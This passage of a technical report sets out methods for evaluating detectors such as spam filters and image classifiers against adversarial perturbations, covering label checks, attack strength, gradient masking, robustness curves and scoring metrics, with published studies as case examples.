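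Reviewers shouldn't know which attack produced an input or whether the detector caught it. *EST-PRM* (2026), which tested models that grade mathematical reasoning, gave 500 altered solutions to three reviewers who knew neither the attack nor the model's score. For an attack that adds unnecessary steps, 99.2% of the solutions kept the same final answer but only 96.4% still had valid reasoning, so checking only the answers would have missed most of the invalid solutions.

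Asking reviewers to do the detector's task is usually better than asking them whether the label has changed. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) had two people answer questions about altered passages, let them leave questions blank, and brought in a third person when they disagreed. To check a spam detector's inputs, reviewers might label each email "spam", "not spam" or "cannot tell". Including unaltered emails would show how often reviewers disagree with the original labels even without perturbation.

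*INFACT* (2026) shows that such a check can also confirm that most labels are unchanged. Its reviewers looked at 200 altered video questions for each type of change and judged separately whether the question was still answerable and whether the correct answer had stayed the same. The answer stayed the same in at least 99.5% of cases for changes such as compression and noise, and in 94.5% for misleading captions.

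Checking labels with a language model instead of people would be cheaper, but the model may be more likely to make mistakes on the heavily perturbed inputs being tested. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,442 human-verified samples from attacks on language models and found that standard judges significantly overestimated the attacks' success. One explanation is that attacks can produce distorted text unlike the examples developers used to validate the judges. Heavily perturbed spam could cause the same problem.

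*Truth or Twist?* (2025) gives an example of how people and models might disagree on a label. After an attack inserts "stock market" into a news item, someone who recognises a famous baseball pitcher's name may still call it sport, while a language model may give more weight to the business terms. An automated judge can help with a large test, but people should check a sample of its decisions at each perturbation level.

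### Correcting the miss rate

Suppose an evaluator attacks 200 spam emails at one perturbation level above the expected budget. The filter misses 80 and detects 120, so the miss rate is 40%. Reviewers relabel all 200 and find that 30 of the missed emails and 10 of the detected ones are no longer spam.

| | Missed | Detected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All altered emails | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| No longer valid | 30 | 10 | 40 |
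| Still valid | 50 | 110 | 160 |

The corrected miss rate is 50/160, or about 31%. Detection rises from 60% to 69%, so with a floor of 65%, the filter would appear to have reached its breaking point only if the correction were left out.

The detected emails need relabelling too. If the evaluator relabelled only the misses, the miss rate would be 50/170, or about 29%, which is too low because it counts ten detections of emails that were no longer spam. The correction also depends on how many of the invalid emails the filter missed. If it had missed 16 of the 40, the same 40% rate as overall, removing them would have left the miss rate unchanged at 64/160.

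In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) made this kind of correction to a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy at the 8-step limit. The classifier got 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled those images. An image stayed in the test if at least two of the four labellers gave it the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. This rule removed 727 images and raised the classifier's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

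They didn't relabel the 7,371 images that the classifier got right. If 5% of those were also invalid, the corrected accuracy would be 78.6%, and if they were invalid as often as the errors, it would return to about 73.7%. An upward correction is plausible, since an attack is more likely to damage the content of an image when it causes an error. But 79.49% is the highest corrected accuracy that their 727 rejections can support.

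The reason each input was invalid is worth recording. In 39% of the rejected images, the classifier and most of the people chose the same wrong class, which suggests that the image had come to look like something else. The others were ambiguous. In a spam test, the filter is correct to let through a message that has become harmless, and letting through gibberish is at worst a nuisance.

After an evaluator discards an invalid miss, the filter might still miss a valid version of the same email. A perturbation level is an upper limit, so an attacker who may change 50% of the words can also use a valid email that evaded the filter with 20% changed. If 12 of the 30 invalid misses had valid evading versions at lower levels, the evaluator should count those versions, which gives 62 misses out of 172, or 36%. For the remaining invalid emails, the evaluator can run the attack again with tighter constraints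 and have people check the results.

### Using an invalid level to test the attack

One could argue that very high perturbation levels are still useful for checking that the attack works, and that the label doesn't matter for this purpose. According to the checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing under high distortion.

Some defences only seem robust because they disrupt the gradients, which attacks use to select the pixels to change. The large perturbations in the study by Tsipras and colleagues helped check for this problem. Following the gradients of their robust models eventually produced recognisable images of other classes, and this change of class suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

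The reply is right about the attack, but then the same result can't count against the detector. If most of the emails altered at a given perturbation level are harmless, a perfect filter would let most of them through and appear to fail, while a filter that kept flagging them would appear robust despite producing false positives. Tramèr and colleagues observed this reversal in their experiments on digit images. When a perturbation had changed the label people gave an image, every model built to resist perturbations agreed with people less often than an undefended model did.

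Evaluators can prevent the mix-up by setting a limit on invalid inputs beforehand. They might use a level with more than 25% invalid inputs only to check the attack, mark it that way on the robustness curve and exclude it when calculating the breaking point. If the expected budget is 10% of words and detection is still above the floor at 30%, the last valid level, then the budget margin is "more than 3", even if detection collapses at 50%.

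## Running attacks at each level and checking that they are strong enough

The evaluator needs attacks that come close to the worst an attacker could do at each level. A weak attack can produce a curve that looks normal, so much of the work is trying to lower it with stronger attacks.

### Two ways to obtain the curve

One way is to run a fixed-budget attack again at every level. For an input x with true label y, the attack looks for the altered input x′ that gives

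max L(f(x′), y), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where f is the model, L is its loss (a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse) and ε is the level under test. For a spam filter, this is the search for the lowest possible score described in the first section. The evaluator counts how many emails still score above the threshold, then moves on to the next ε.

The other way is a minimum-norm attack, which has no limit set in advance and looks for the smallest change that works:

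r(x) = min d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ y.

This produces a distance r(x) for each input. Detection at level ε is the share of inputs with r(x) above ε, so the distances give the whole curve at once. Suppose the smallest successful changes for five spam emails are 0, 4, 9, 15 and 30 words. Detection is then 80% with no changes, 60% at 5 words, 40% at 10, 20% at 20 and zero at 30. Biggio and Roli objected to averaging such distances, but the curve keeps all of them.

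With perfect searches, the two methods would give the same curve, since a successful change within ε exists exactly when r(x) is at most ε. A fixed-budget attack is more convenient if the operator later moves the filter's threshold, because it returns the lowest score it found for each email and the evaluator can reuse those scores. A minimum-norm attack stops just past the current threshold, so the evaluator has to run it again.

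*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) introduced a minimum-norm attack that starts from an image the model already gets wrong, often far from the original, and follows the boundary where the model's answer changes back towards the original. Gradient-based attacks usually start near the original and head for that boundary. On a digit classifier trained to resist attacks, the new attack found a median distance of 1.15, while an established minimum-norm attack found 3.24. With a floor of 50%, an evaluator using only the older attack would have put the breaking point almost three times too high.

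The most common fixed-budget attack on neural networks is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each feature increases. One step is

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · φ(∇L(xₖ))),

where ∇L is the gradient, φ turns it into a direction, α is the step size, and Π (the projection) moves the result back to the nearest allowed point if the step went past the limit. If the limit applies to the straight-line distance between the two inputs, known as the L2 distance, φ divides the gradient by its own length. If the limit applies to each feature separately, known as an L∞ limit, φ keeps only the plus or minus signs.

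Take an input with two features, an L2 limit of 1, and an attack that has so far raised both features by 0.6. If the gradient points along the first feature and α is 0.5, the step makes the changes 1.1 and 0.6, which have a combined length of 1.25. The projection shrinks them to 0.88 and 0.48, which brings the length back to 1. The attack repeats this tens or hundreds of times. (Nobody can change a word by half a unit, so attacks on text usually use gradients or repeated queries to rank possible replacements, and then try the most promising ones.)

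### What to run at each level

The easiest test to run is a random control, which changes as much of the input as the attack does but picks the changes at random. For a spam filter, it might replace 20 randomly chosen words with random synonyms. The control shows how much detection falls from the amount of change alone. It can also reveal a weak attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred inputs. If one of them works where the main attack failed, the main attack needs improving.

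The evaluator next runs transferred attacks, altering inputs to fool a different model, called a surrogate, and then giving them to the detector. A good surrogate is as similar to the detector as possible, such as the same network trained on the same data without the defence. The altered inputs should fool the surrogate by a wide margin. Transferred attacks don't use the detector's gradients, so they often work when those gradients are misleading.

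The evaluator then attacks the detector directly. A white-box attack has full access to the detector's internals and normally uses its gradients. A query-based attack submits altered inputs and uses the detector's scores, or only its decisions to flag or not flag each input. Query-based attacks can take more than 100,000 queries per input, but they can succeed where gradient-based attacks fail.

A white-box attacker can do everything that attackers with less access can, so her attacks should do at least as well as theirs. If transferred inputs or query-based attacks do better, the reason is probably gradient masking. The gradients are then too small, noisy or misleading to guide the white-box attack, although changes that evade the detector still exist.

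An adaptive attack accounts for how the particular detector works. If a spam filter corrects spelling before scoring, the attack must search for changes that survive the correction. If a detector makes random choices, the attack averages the gradient over many of them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* treats an evaluation without adaptive attacks as having very limited value, and results for published defences support this. Brendel and colleagues list several defences with their claimed accuracy and the best result from outside testers. Accuracy fell from a claimed 99.06% to 3.6% for one defence and from 27.9% to 0.6% for another, but only from 47.04% to 44.71% for a third.

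Every attack also needs enough steps. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 pretrained image models with 10 and then 200 steps of PGD, keeping the L2 limit at 0.25. Of the images it originally classified correctly, ViT-B/16 still got 60.1% right after 10 steps, but only 8.4% after 200. Another model lost just 2 percentage points between 10 and 200 steps. Across all 42 models, the result after 10 steps was practically uncorrelated with how much more a model lost by 200 steps (rank correlation −0.006).

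The longer attacks took about 41 GPU-hours, compared with 2 for the short ones, so testing every model thoroughly may take too much compute. To choose which models to test further, Huang and colleagues measured how much more damage 10 steps did than a single step, relative to the damage predicted from the original gradient. All 11 models chosen this way were among the 17 that later lost at least 20 points. Choosing by accuracy after 10 steps found only 5 of the 17.

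A simple check is to double the number of steps and see whether more inputs evade detection. The evaluator should repeat this check at the higher levels, because a larger limit generally takes more steps to explore. With a step size of 0.01, for instance, 40 steps can't change any feature by more than 0.4, so raising the limit from 0.4 to 0.8 would have no effect. The curve would flatten because of the attack settings, and the detector would look robust.

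Finally, the evaluator keeps the attacker's best result for each input across all the attacks. Suppose one attack gets 20 of 100 spam emails past a filter and another gets 25 past it, with 10 emails in common. The stronger attack alone leaves detection at 75%. But an attacker can use whichever attack works on each email, so 35 emails get through and worst-case detection is 65%. Two attacks that work in different ways will usually lower this figure more than several versions of the same attack.

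If the detector makes random choices, keeping the best result from repeated attempts can count lucky misses as successful attacks. A detector that catches an unaltered spam email 90% of the time has about an 88% chance of missing it at least once in 20 attempts. The evaluator should pick the best altered input, then score it again with fresh random choices, unless real attackers can also send the same message 20 times.

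### Random and optimised changes of the same size

At a level where an attack makes detection fail, a random change of the same length often barely lowers it. The simplest example is a linear detector, whose score w·x is a weighted sum of the features. A change of length ε alters the score by ε‖w‖cos θ, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and θ is the angle between the change and w. An attacker moves in the direction opposite to w and lowers the score by ε‖w‖. A random change is nearly perpendicular to w, with |cos θ| typically about 1/√D for D features, so it alters the score by only about ε‖w‖/√D.

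A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 values, so random noise typically has about 1/55 of the effect of the best attack. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, it has about 1/388. Half of the random changes also move the score against the attacker.

Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, compared the effects of attacks and random noise on ordinary image classifiers. He tried up to 700,000 random changes per image and counted the image as misclassified if any of them caused an error. Random noise still produced far fewer errors than attacks of the same size, except when the perturbations were large.

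Rossolini then measured how closely noise has to follow an attack's direction before it causes errors. He biased the noise towards that direction with a strength κ, which is zero for ordinary noise. On ResNet-50, a standard network, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, a 20-step PGD attack succeeded on practically every image. At a κ of about 19, which Rossolini treats as still fairly close to random, only 3.1% of the noisy images caused errors. The error rate didn't reach 25% until κ was 165. A weaker one-step attack succeeded on 90.9% of images, but noise around its directions caused errors 14.4% of the time at a κ of about 19.

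Rossolini concludes that an attack's success rate can be a misleading guide to the risk from accidental noise. That seems right for a camera with a faulty sensor. But a spammer searches for changes that work, so it doesn't matter how rarely those changes would occur by chance. Good results under random changes are evidence that a detector can handle typing mistakes and transmission errors, but they are no reason to discount bad results under attack.

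### Why the curve cannot rise

Because a perturbation level is an upper limit, any email that evades the filter at one level also counts as a success at every higher level, so true worst-case detection can't rise as the level increases. If measured detection falls to 62% at a 15% word rate and then rises to 70% at 20%, the attack did worse even though it was allowed to change more words. The evaluator should look for the fault and, in the meantime, count the emails that evaded the filter at 15% as successes at 20% too, which brings detection at 20% down to 62% or lower.

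The rule doesn't apply to noise of one exact size, or to Blakely's industrial disturbances, where larger changes are usually easier to detect.

The same reasoning applies across different measures of size. If every change allowed under one limit is also allowed under another, any attack that succeeds under the first also counts as a success under the second. A change of at most c to each of D values has an L2 length of at most c√D, so an attack with a per-value limit of c gives an upper bound on the L2 curve at c√D.

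### The unbounded attack and its limits

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends extending the curve of attack success rate against perturbation budget until it reaches 100%, since an attacker with no limit could always replace the input with a real example of another class. If an unlimited attack fails on some inputs, the evaluator is applying it incorrectly.

An image model is certain to fail if the attacker's budget is large enough. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and the attacker may change each by up to 0.5, she can turn every image into the same plain grey. The model then gives the same answer for all of them, so it can't do better than guessing.

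The argument assumes that the attacker can reach an input that the detector doesn't flag. An attacker with no restrictions can do this as long as such an input exists. But suppose a spam email has to keep its link, which adds 5 points to its score, and all other changes together can remove at most 3 points. The score can't fall below 2, so a filter with a threshold of 1 will catch the email however much the spammer changes.

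An attacker who can only add content may face a similar barrier. Suppose an email scores 6 and the threshold is 4. If adding every word with a negative weight lowers the score by 1.5 in total, the score can't drop below 4.5 and the email stays flagged. The malware detectors mentioned earlier have scores that never fall when content is added, so such an attacker can't hide any program these detectors already catch, and a flat curve is the correct result.

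In these cases, a curve that levels off above zero could mean that the detector is strong or that the attack is stuck, and raising the limit won't show which. The evaluator needs the true minimum score over all the changes the attacker can make. For a filter that adds up word weights, sorting the words by weight gives this minimum exactly. Exact search is also possible for some detectors built from decision trees, as the network case later in the report shows.

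For neural networks, the alternative is a proof that no allowed change to a given input can evade detection. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends proofs where possible, but notes that they often require too much computation even for modest networks. They also usually cover only the specific inputs tested.

If neither an exact search nor a proof is feasible, the evaluator can still test the attack indirectly. They can temporarily lift the restrictions and confirm that the attack reaches 100% success, or keep the restrictions and attack a deliberately weak detector that is known to be evadable under them. Passing both checks makes a simple programming error less likely, but the attack could still get stuck on the real detector.

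### A classifier trained by reinforcement learning

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The model guessed a class, making half of its guesses at random, and received a reward when it was right. With an L2 limit of 7.0 on CIFAR-10 images, 250 steps of PGD reduced an ordinary six-layer network to 5.00% accuracy, while the same network trained by reinforcement learning was still 55.77% accurate. This limit is above the 4.7 at which Tsipras and colleagues warned that an image's content can change.

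The unbounded-attack rule doesn't show that the result is wrong. Turning one of these images grey can take an L2 distance of up to about 28, so the curve stops before the level where failure is certain. Other attacks in the same paper are more informative. Zou and colleagues attacked ordinarily trained networks of the same design, again with a limit of 7.0, and then tested the classifier on the altered images. Its accuracy was only about 8%.

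They also ran PGD with a limit on how much each pixel value could change. For these images, a change of at most 16/255 per value has an L2 length of at most 3.48, so it also falls within an L2 limit of 3.5. The table pairs each L2 limit with the largest tested per-value limit that fits within it.

| L2 limit | Accuracy left by the L2 attack | Per-value limit that fits inside | Accuracy left by the per-value attack |
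|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.17% | 2/255 | 71.88% |
| 1.0 | 70.11% | 4/255 | 49.28% |
| 2.0 | 69.05% | 8/255 | 15.76% |
| 3.5 | 65.52% | 16/255 | 4.18% |

Worst-case accuracy is therefore at most about 4% at L2 limits of both 3.5 and 7.0, although the L2 curve shows 65.52% at 3.5. Separate runs may differ a little, but not by enough to explain a gap of 60 points. For the classifier attacked directly at 7.0, for example, the paper's transfer results give 48.84% and its main results give 55.77%.

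Zou and colleagues found that successive PGD steps mostly agreed in direction on the ordinary network but often conflicted on this classifier. This is gradient masking. They also write that small gradients limit the size of each step, but their L2 attack divides the gradient by its length, so small gradients can't shorten the steps. The unreliable directions are probably the more important cause.

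They also ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that includes a random search called Square. Against the full collection, the classifier had 11.96% accuracy and the ordinary network 11.6%, so the classifier's apparent advantage almost disappeared.

The L2 attack also did poorly on some networks with no defence. A ResNet-18 pretrained on other images and then trained normally kept 67.61% accuracy at a budget of 7.0. Zou and colleagues suggest that deeper networks learn smoother representations, but it seems at least as likely that the attack was failing.

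They acknowledge that reinforcement learning made successful changes harder to find but didn't remove them, and recommend combining it with training on attacked images. The result at 7.0 is good evidence that this version of PGD fails on the classifier, but it can't establish a breaking point or a budget margin. They ran no attack designed for the classifier, so even 4% may be too high.

### DRIFT

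In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) placed one of four small filters, picked at random for each image, in front of an existing image classifier. They trained the filters to have gradients that point in different directions, so that a change designed for one would be less likely to work on another.

Guesmi and Shafique first tested an attacker who knew the classifier but not the filters. With ViT-B/16 as the classifier, accuracy was 80.48% without an attack and still 58.62% at a limit of 20/255 (about 0.08) per pixel value. As with the other curve, the test stopped well short of the level at which failure is certain, which is 0.5 in this case. They call these results an upper bound on robustness, and they also ran an adaptive attack that averaged the gradient over several random choices of filter at each step.

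| Limit per pixel value | Attacker unaware of the filters | Adaptive, 5 choices | Adaptive, 10 choices | Adaptive, 20 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 76.13% | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% |
| 4/255 | 74.66% | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 68.25% | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |
| 16/255 | 62.96% | – | – | – |
| 20/255 | 58.62% | – | – | – |

The adaptive tests stopped at 8/255, but any attack that succeeds within that budget is also allowed at 20/255. Worst-case accuracy at 20/255 is therefore at most 18.47%, about 40 points below the figure for the unaware attacker. It is probably lower still, because the attack hadn't reached its full strength at 8/255, where going from 10 to 20 choices lowered accuracy by another 6.34 points.

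This also affects the paper's main comparison with other defences, where DRIFT has 56.74% accuracy at 4/255 under an adaptive attack. That is close to the table's result with 5 choices, and 20 choices reduced accuracy to 38.57%. A second adaptive attack in the comparison left accuracy higher, at 64.17%. It replaced the filters' gradients with a rough approximation, which is useful when a component has no usable gradient. DRIFT's filters have usable gradients, so the approximation probably just weakened the attack.

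Guesmi and Shafique checked for gradient masking by comparing the slopes predicted from the gradients with those measured after tiny changes to the images. The two agreed closely, and the gradients were neither extremely small nor extremely large. This is reasonable evidence that the gradients were correct near each image, but not that the attack found the most damaging change within the limit. They also plotted the loss along two random directions and found a smooth, nearly flat surface. Random directions usually have little effect in an image with about 150,000 values, so the plot is weak evidence about the direction an attacker would choose.

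Square, the random search attack, left 77.30% accuracy at 4/255 after up to 5,000 queries per image. This may reflect the model's randomness rather than its robustness, since *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* lists randomised models as the most common reason for gradient-free attacks to fail. A more useful test would run the adaptive attack at 16/255 and 20/255, doubling the number of filter choices until accuracy stopped falling.

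## Scoring the results and comparing detectors

After running the attacks, the evaluator has a detection rate for every detector at every perturbation level. Evaluators usually reduce these rates to a few scores to compare detectors. Different scores can rank the detectors differently, mainly because they give different weight to perturbation levels above the expected budget.

### The curve and the scores taken from it

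Let τ be the threshold at the detector's operating point, which stays the same at every perturbation level. Worst-case detection at level ε is

D(ε) = (1/n) · Σ 1[sᵢ(ε) > τ],

where n is the number of unwanted inputs and sᵢ(ε) is the lowest score that any attack found for input i with changes of at most ε. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Plotting D(ε) against ε gives the robustness curve, and the usual scores follow from it.

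| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Nominal detection | D(0) |
| Drop from nominal detection | D(0) − D(ε) |
| Normalised area up to level E | (1/E) · ∫₀ᴱ D(ε) dε |
| Breaking point ε\* for a floor F | the smallest ε at which D(ε) < F |
| Budget margin | ε\* divided by the expected budget |

The normalised area is the average height of the curve between 0 and E. Evaluators test only a few levels, so they join the points with straight lines and add up the area underneath.

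None of these scores means much without a fixed false-positive rate. A detector that flags every input has 100% detection at all levels, a perfect area and no breaking point. Less obviously, a filter run at a 5% false-positive rate has a lower threshold than it would at 1%, which raises its whole curve. The set of harmless inputs used to choose the threshold also has to be large. If a filter flags 10 of 1,000 harmless emails, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. With 100 flagged out of 10,000, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%. (These rates are for unaltered harmless inputs. Edited harmless text is a separate problem, which the section on AI-text detectors takes up.)

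Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer gave an early formal definition of the curve in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019). They plotted the error rate, so their curve rises as the perturbation grows. They distinguished it from a "margin curve", which counts an input only if a perturbation changes the classifier's prediction, so it always starts at zero.

The drop in a detector's detection rate under attack can be misleading unless it is reported alongside the nominal rate, which is the detection rate without an attack. Suppose one spam filter's detection rate falls from 70% to 63% under attack, and another's falls from 98% to 85%. The first filter's rate drops by only 7 points instead of 13, and it still catches 90% as much spam as it did without the attack, compared with 87% for the second. But under attack, the first filter lets through 37% of the spam, while the second lets through 15%.

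### Two detectors with crossing curves

Suppose an evaluator compares two spam filters, A and B, both at a 1% false-positive rate. The expected budget is 10% of words, and the detection floor is 80%. These figures are invented.

| Words the attacker may change | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case detection, A | 98% | 96% | 94% | 60% | 25% | 10% |
| Worst-case detection, B | 95% | 92% | 90% | 85% | 78% | 70% |

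Detector A is better at every level up to the budget. Between 10% and 20%, A loses 3.4 points of detection for each extra percentage point of words perturbed, while B loses 0.5. A's 4-point lead at 10% therefore disappears after about 1.4 more percentage points (4/(3.4 − 0.5)), and the curves cross near 11.4%.

A reaches the floor at 10 + 14/3.4, or about 14.1% of words. B reaches it at 20 + 5/0.7, or about 27.1%.

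| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop from nominal detection at 10% of words | 4 points | 5 points |
| Drop from nominal detection at 20% of words | 38 points | 10 points |
| Breaking point | 14.1% | 27.1% |
| Budget margin | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Normalised area up to 10% of words | 96.0% | 92.3% |
| Normalised area up to 40% of words | 58.3% | 83.8% |

The straight lines between the tested levels are a guess, and the earlier example with a breaking point of 12% showed how wrong they can be. But B has the larger margin whatever the shape of the curves between those levels. True worst-case detection can't rise with the level, so A must break between 10% and 20%, and B between 20% and 30%. The curves could cross anywhere between 10% and 20%, so an evaluator who cares about where they cross should test more levels in that range.

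A floor above about 89% detection, where the curves cross, reverses the ranking. With a floor of 90%, A's margin is 1.1 and B's is 1.0. This is another reason to set the floor before seeing any results.

### Sampling error

A detection rate p measured on n inputs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% range extends about two standard errors either side of p. With 500 spam emails, A's 94% at the expected budget is accurate to within about 2 points, and B's 90% to within about 2.6.

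A misses 30 of the 500 emails and B misses 50, so A leads by 4 points. If the evaluator tested the filters on different emails, the uncertainty in that lead would be plus or minus 3.4 points, and the lead would be just large enough to suggest a real difference. Testing both on the same emails is better, because emails that both filters miss then cancel out in the comparison. If the filters have 25 misses in common, A alone misses 5 emails, B alone misses 25, and the uncertainty shrinks to about 2.1 points.

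A breaking point is less certain when the curve is flatter. Near 80% detection, the sampling error is about 3.5 points. A's curve is steep there, so this error shifts its breaking point by only about one percentage point of words, which gives a margin between 1.3 and 1.5. B's curve is much flatter, so its breaking point could be from about 22% to 32% of words, which gives a margin between 2.2 and 3.2. A sample of 500 emails is far too small to justify reporting B's margin as 2.71.

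A larger sample reduces sampling error, which can push the curve up or down, but it doesn't correct the error from a weak attack. A weak attack always makes the curve too high, and it may raise one detector's curve more than the other's.

### The Robustness Index

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, used a score called the Robustness Index to compare detectors of phishing websites and network attacks:

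RI = (1/ε_max) · ∫₀^ε_max Acc(ε) dε.

The index is a normalised area calculated with accuracy instead of detection. The paper tests ten perturbation levels, from no change to changes of 0.30 standard deviations in every feature. It notes that two index values are comparable only if both use the same ε_max.

Accuracy is an awkward measure for a detector because it counts false positives as well as misses. In one experiment, a model's accuracy under attack fell almost to zero, which can only happen if the attack also makes harmless inputs look malicious. Someone running a phishing site has no reason to do that. The index therefore mixes the misses an attacker wants with false alarms she probably doesn't want, and it doesn't measure how either filter would perform at a 1% false-positive rate.

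The results on phishing sites also show how much the score depends on the attack. The two models, Random Forest and XGBoost, both combine many decision trees and had almost identical accuracy without an attack (0.977 and 0.981).

| Attack | Robustness Index, Random Forest | Robustness Index, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 0.915 | 0.980 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.805 | 0.653 |
| Square | 0.793 | 0.362 |

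XGBoost appears almost unbreakable, and the better choice, when ZOO is the only attack used. ZOO makes tiny changes to an input to estimate the slope of the model's score. XGBoost's score is flat between sudden jumps, so tiny changes usually have no effect and ZOO can't tell which direction to take. Rajhans and Khawarev gave ZOO up to ten times as many steps, and XGBoost's index didn't change. Square tries larger random changes and doesn't need a slope.

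An evaluator should therefore compute the area from the worst-case curve rather than from the curve for a single attack. On these figures, the worst-case index is at most 0.793 for Random Forest and 0.362 for XGBoost. The gap is far too large to be sampling error, but its exact size is uncertain because each figure comes from a single run on 300 inputs, or 120 for HopSkipJump.

### A breakpoint without a fixed floor

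*Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, 2026) develops similar scores for a different problem, in which an attacker tricks a security-testing tool into confirming a flaw that isn't there. Its curve F(α) is the share of cases in which the trick works when the attacker controls a fraction α of the evidence, so a higher curve is worse. The normalised area under this curve is calculated in the same way as the Robustness Index, but a smaller value is better.

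Their breakpoint needs no floor. It is the smallest budget at which the failure rate has completed half of its own rise:

α\* = min{α : F(α) ≥ F_min + ½(F_max − F_min)}.

The halfway point is convenient if nobody can say how much detection is enough, but it measures something different from a breaking point. Suppose F is the miss rate. Filter A's miss rate rises from 2% to 90%, so it reaches its halfway point of 46% when about 21.7% of words are changed. Filter B's rises from 5% to 30%, so it reaches its halfway point of 17.5% at about 23.6%. These breakpoints are almost the same, although A detects only 54% of the spam at its breakpoint and B detects 82.5%.

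The halfway point also moves if the evaluator tests at higher perturbation levels. Suppose B is tested at 50% of words as well and detects 60% of the spam there. Its highest miss rate rises to 40%, which moves the halfway point to 22.5% and the breakpoint from 23.6% to about 30.6%, even though B's results at the earlier levels are unchanged. With a fixed floor of 80%, the breakpoint would have stayed the same.

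Fujiyama and Shamim also set a noise floor, which is the smallest rise they treat as real:

noise floor = max(0.05, 2√(F̄(1 − F̄)/n), 2/n),

where F̄ is the average failure rate and n is the number of cases behind each point. B's average miss rate over the six levels is 15%. With 500 emails, the noise floor is 5 points, so B's rise of 25 points easily counts. With 50 emails it would be 10 points, and with 10 it would be about 23, leaving B's decline barely distinguishable from chance. This rule is worth borrowing for any robustness test, since small samples can easily produce a bump that looks like a weakness.

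If the rise is above the noise floor, they label its shape. A curve is a "cliff" if it goes from 10% to 90% of its rise within a quarter of the tested range, and "gradual" otherwise. Filter A does this between about 11.4% and 34.1% of words. That is 57% of a range that ends at 40%, so A counts as gradual, even though its detection falls 34 points between 10% and 20% of words. If the evaluator tested up to 100% of words and A's detection stayed at 10% beyond 40%, the same decline would take up 23% of the range and count as a cliff. Fujiyama and Shamim's range has a natural end because they measure a share of the evidence, which can't go above 100%, but many perturbation measures have no such limit.

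### Rankings that depend on the budget

The crossing between filters A and B is invented, but researchers have found plenty of real ones among image classifiers.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, tested 16 defended and undefended models against 15 attacks. Two of the strongest models, PGD-AT and TRADES, were trained on attacked images whose pixel values had changed by up to 8/255, or about 0.03. At that limit, TRADES had 56.8% accuracy under one of the standard attacks and PGD-AT had 48.3%. TRADES was still more accurate at 0.05, but PGD-AT was more accurate at 0.15. Dong and colleagues concluded that a comparison at one budget can't establish which defence is better, and advised researchers to report results mainly as robustness curves.

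This crossing happened above the budget both models had trained for, so a test that stopped at that budget would have missed it. But it may not be a good reason to prefer PGD-AT. A limit of 0.15 is almost five times the training budget and allows an L2 distance of up to 8.3, well past the 4.7 at which Tsipras and colleagues warned that an image's content can change. Someone would have to check that the images still match their labels before counting the result in PGD-AT's favour.

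Rankings can also change within the usual range. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured the error rates of four small CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with different methods to resist attacks. The table shows these rates converted to accuracy.

| Limit per pixel value | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Margin method with adversarial training | Universal margin method |
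|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a perturbation limit of 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. Researchers commonly use limits of all three sizes, so a paper could reasonably have picked any one of them. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported only a single limit.

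They also prove that testing a few more levels can't rule out the problem. For any two sets of levels with none in common, there is some dataset and some pair of classifiers such that one classifier wins at every level in one set and loses at every level in the other. So two filters tested at 5%, 10% and 20% of words could, in principle, rank in the opposite order at 7% and 15%. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

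Changing the unit can reverse a ranking as well. Göpfert and colleagues show that for a linear classifier, switching between the common distance measures only stretches or squeezes the curve. But the amount of stretching depends on the classifier. Suppose one filter breaks at 10 and another at 12, and a new unit multiplies the levels by 3 for the first and by 2 for the second. They now break at 30 and 24, so the first filter breaks later than the second.

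For other classifiers, the shape of the curve can change too. Göpfert and colleagues give an example in which a set of points all lie at an L2 distance of 1 from a curved boundary. When perturbations are measured in L2, every point fails at the same level and the curve drops abruptly. When they are measured by the largest change to any one feature, or by the sum of the changes, the points fail at different levels and the decline is spread out. An abrupt failure may therefore partly reflect how the evaluator measured the perturbation.

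### *Adversarial Frontiers*

The largest of these comparisons, *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), measured full curves for 30 image classifiers with defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. It used 1,000 images per classifier and four measures of perturbation size: the number of changed values (L0), the sum of all changes (L1), L2 and L∞.

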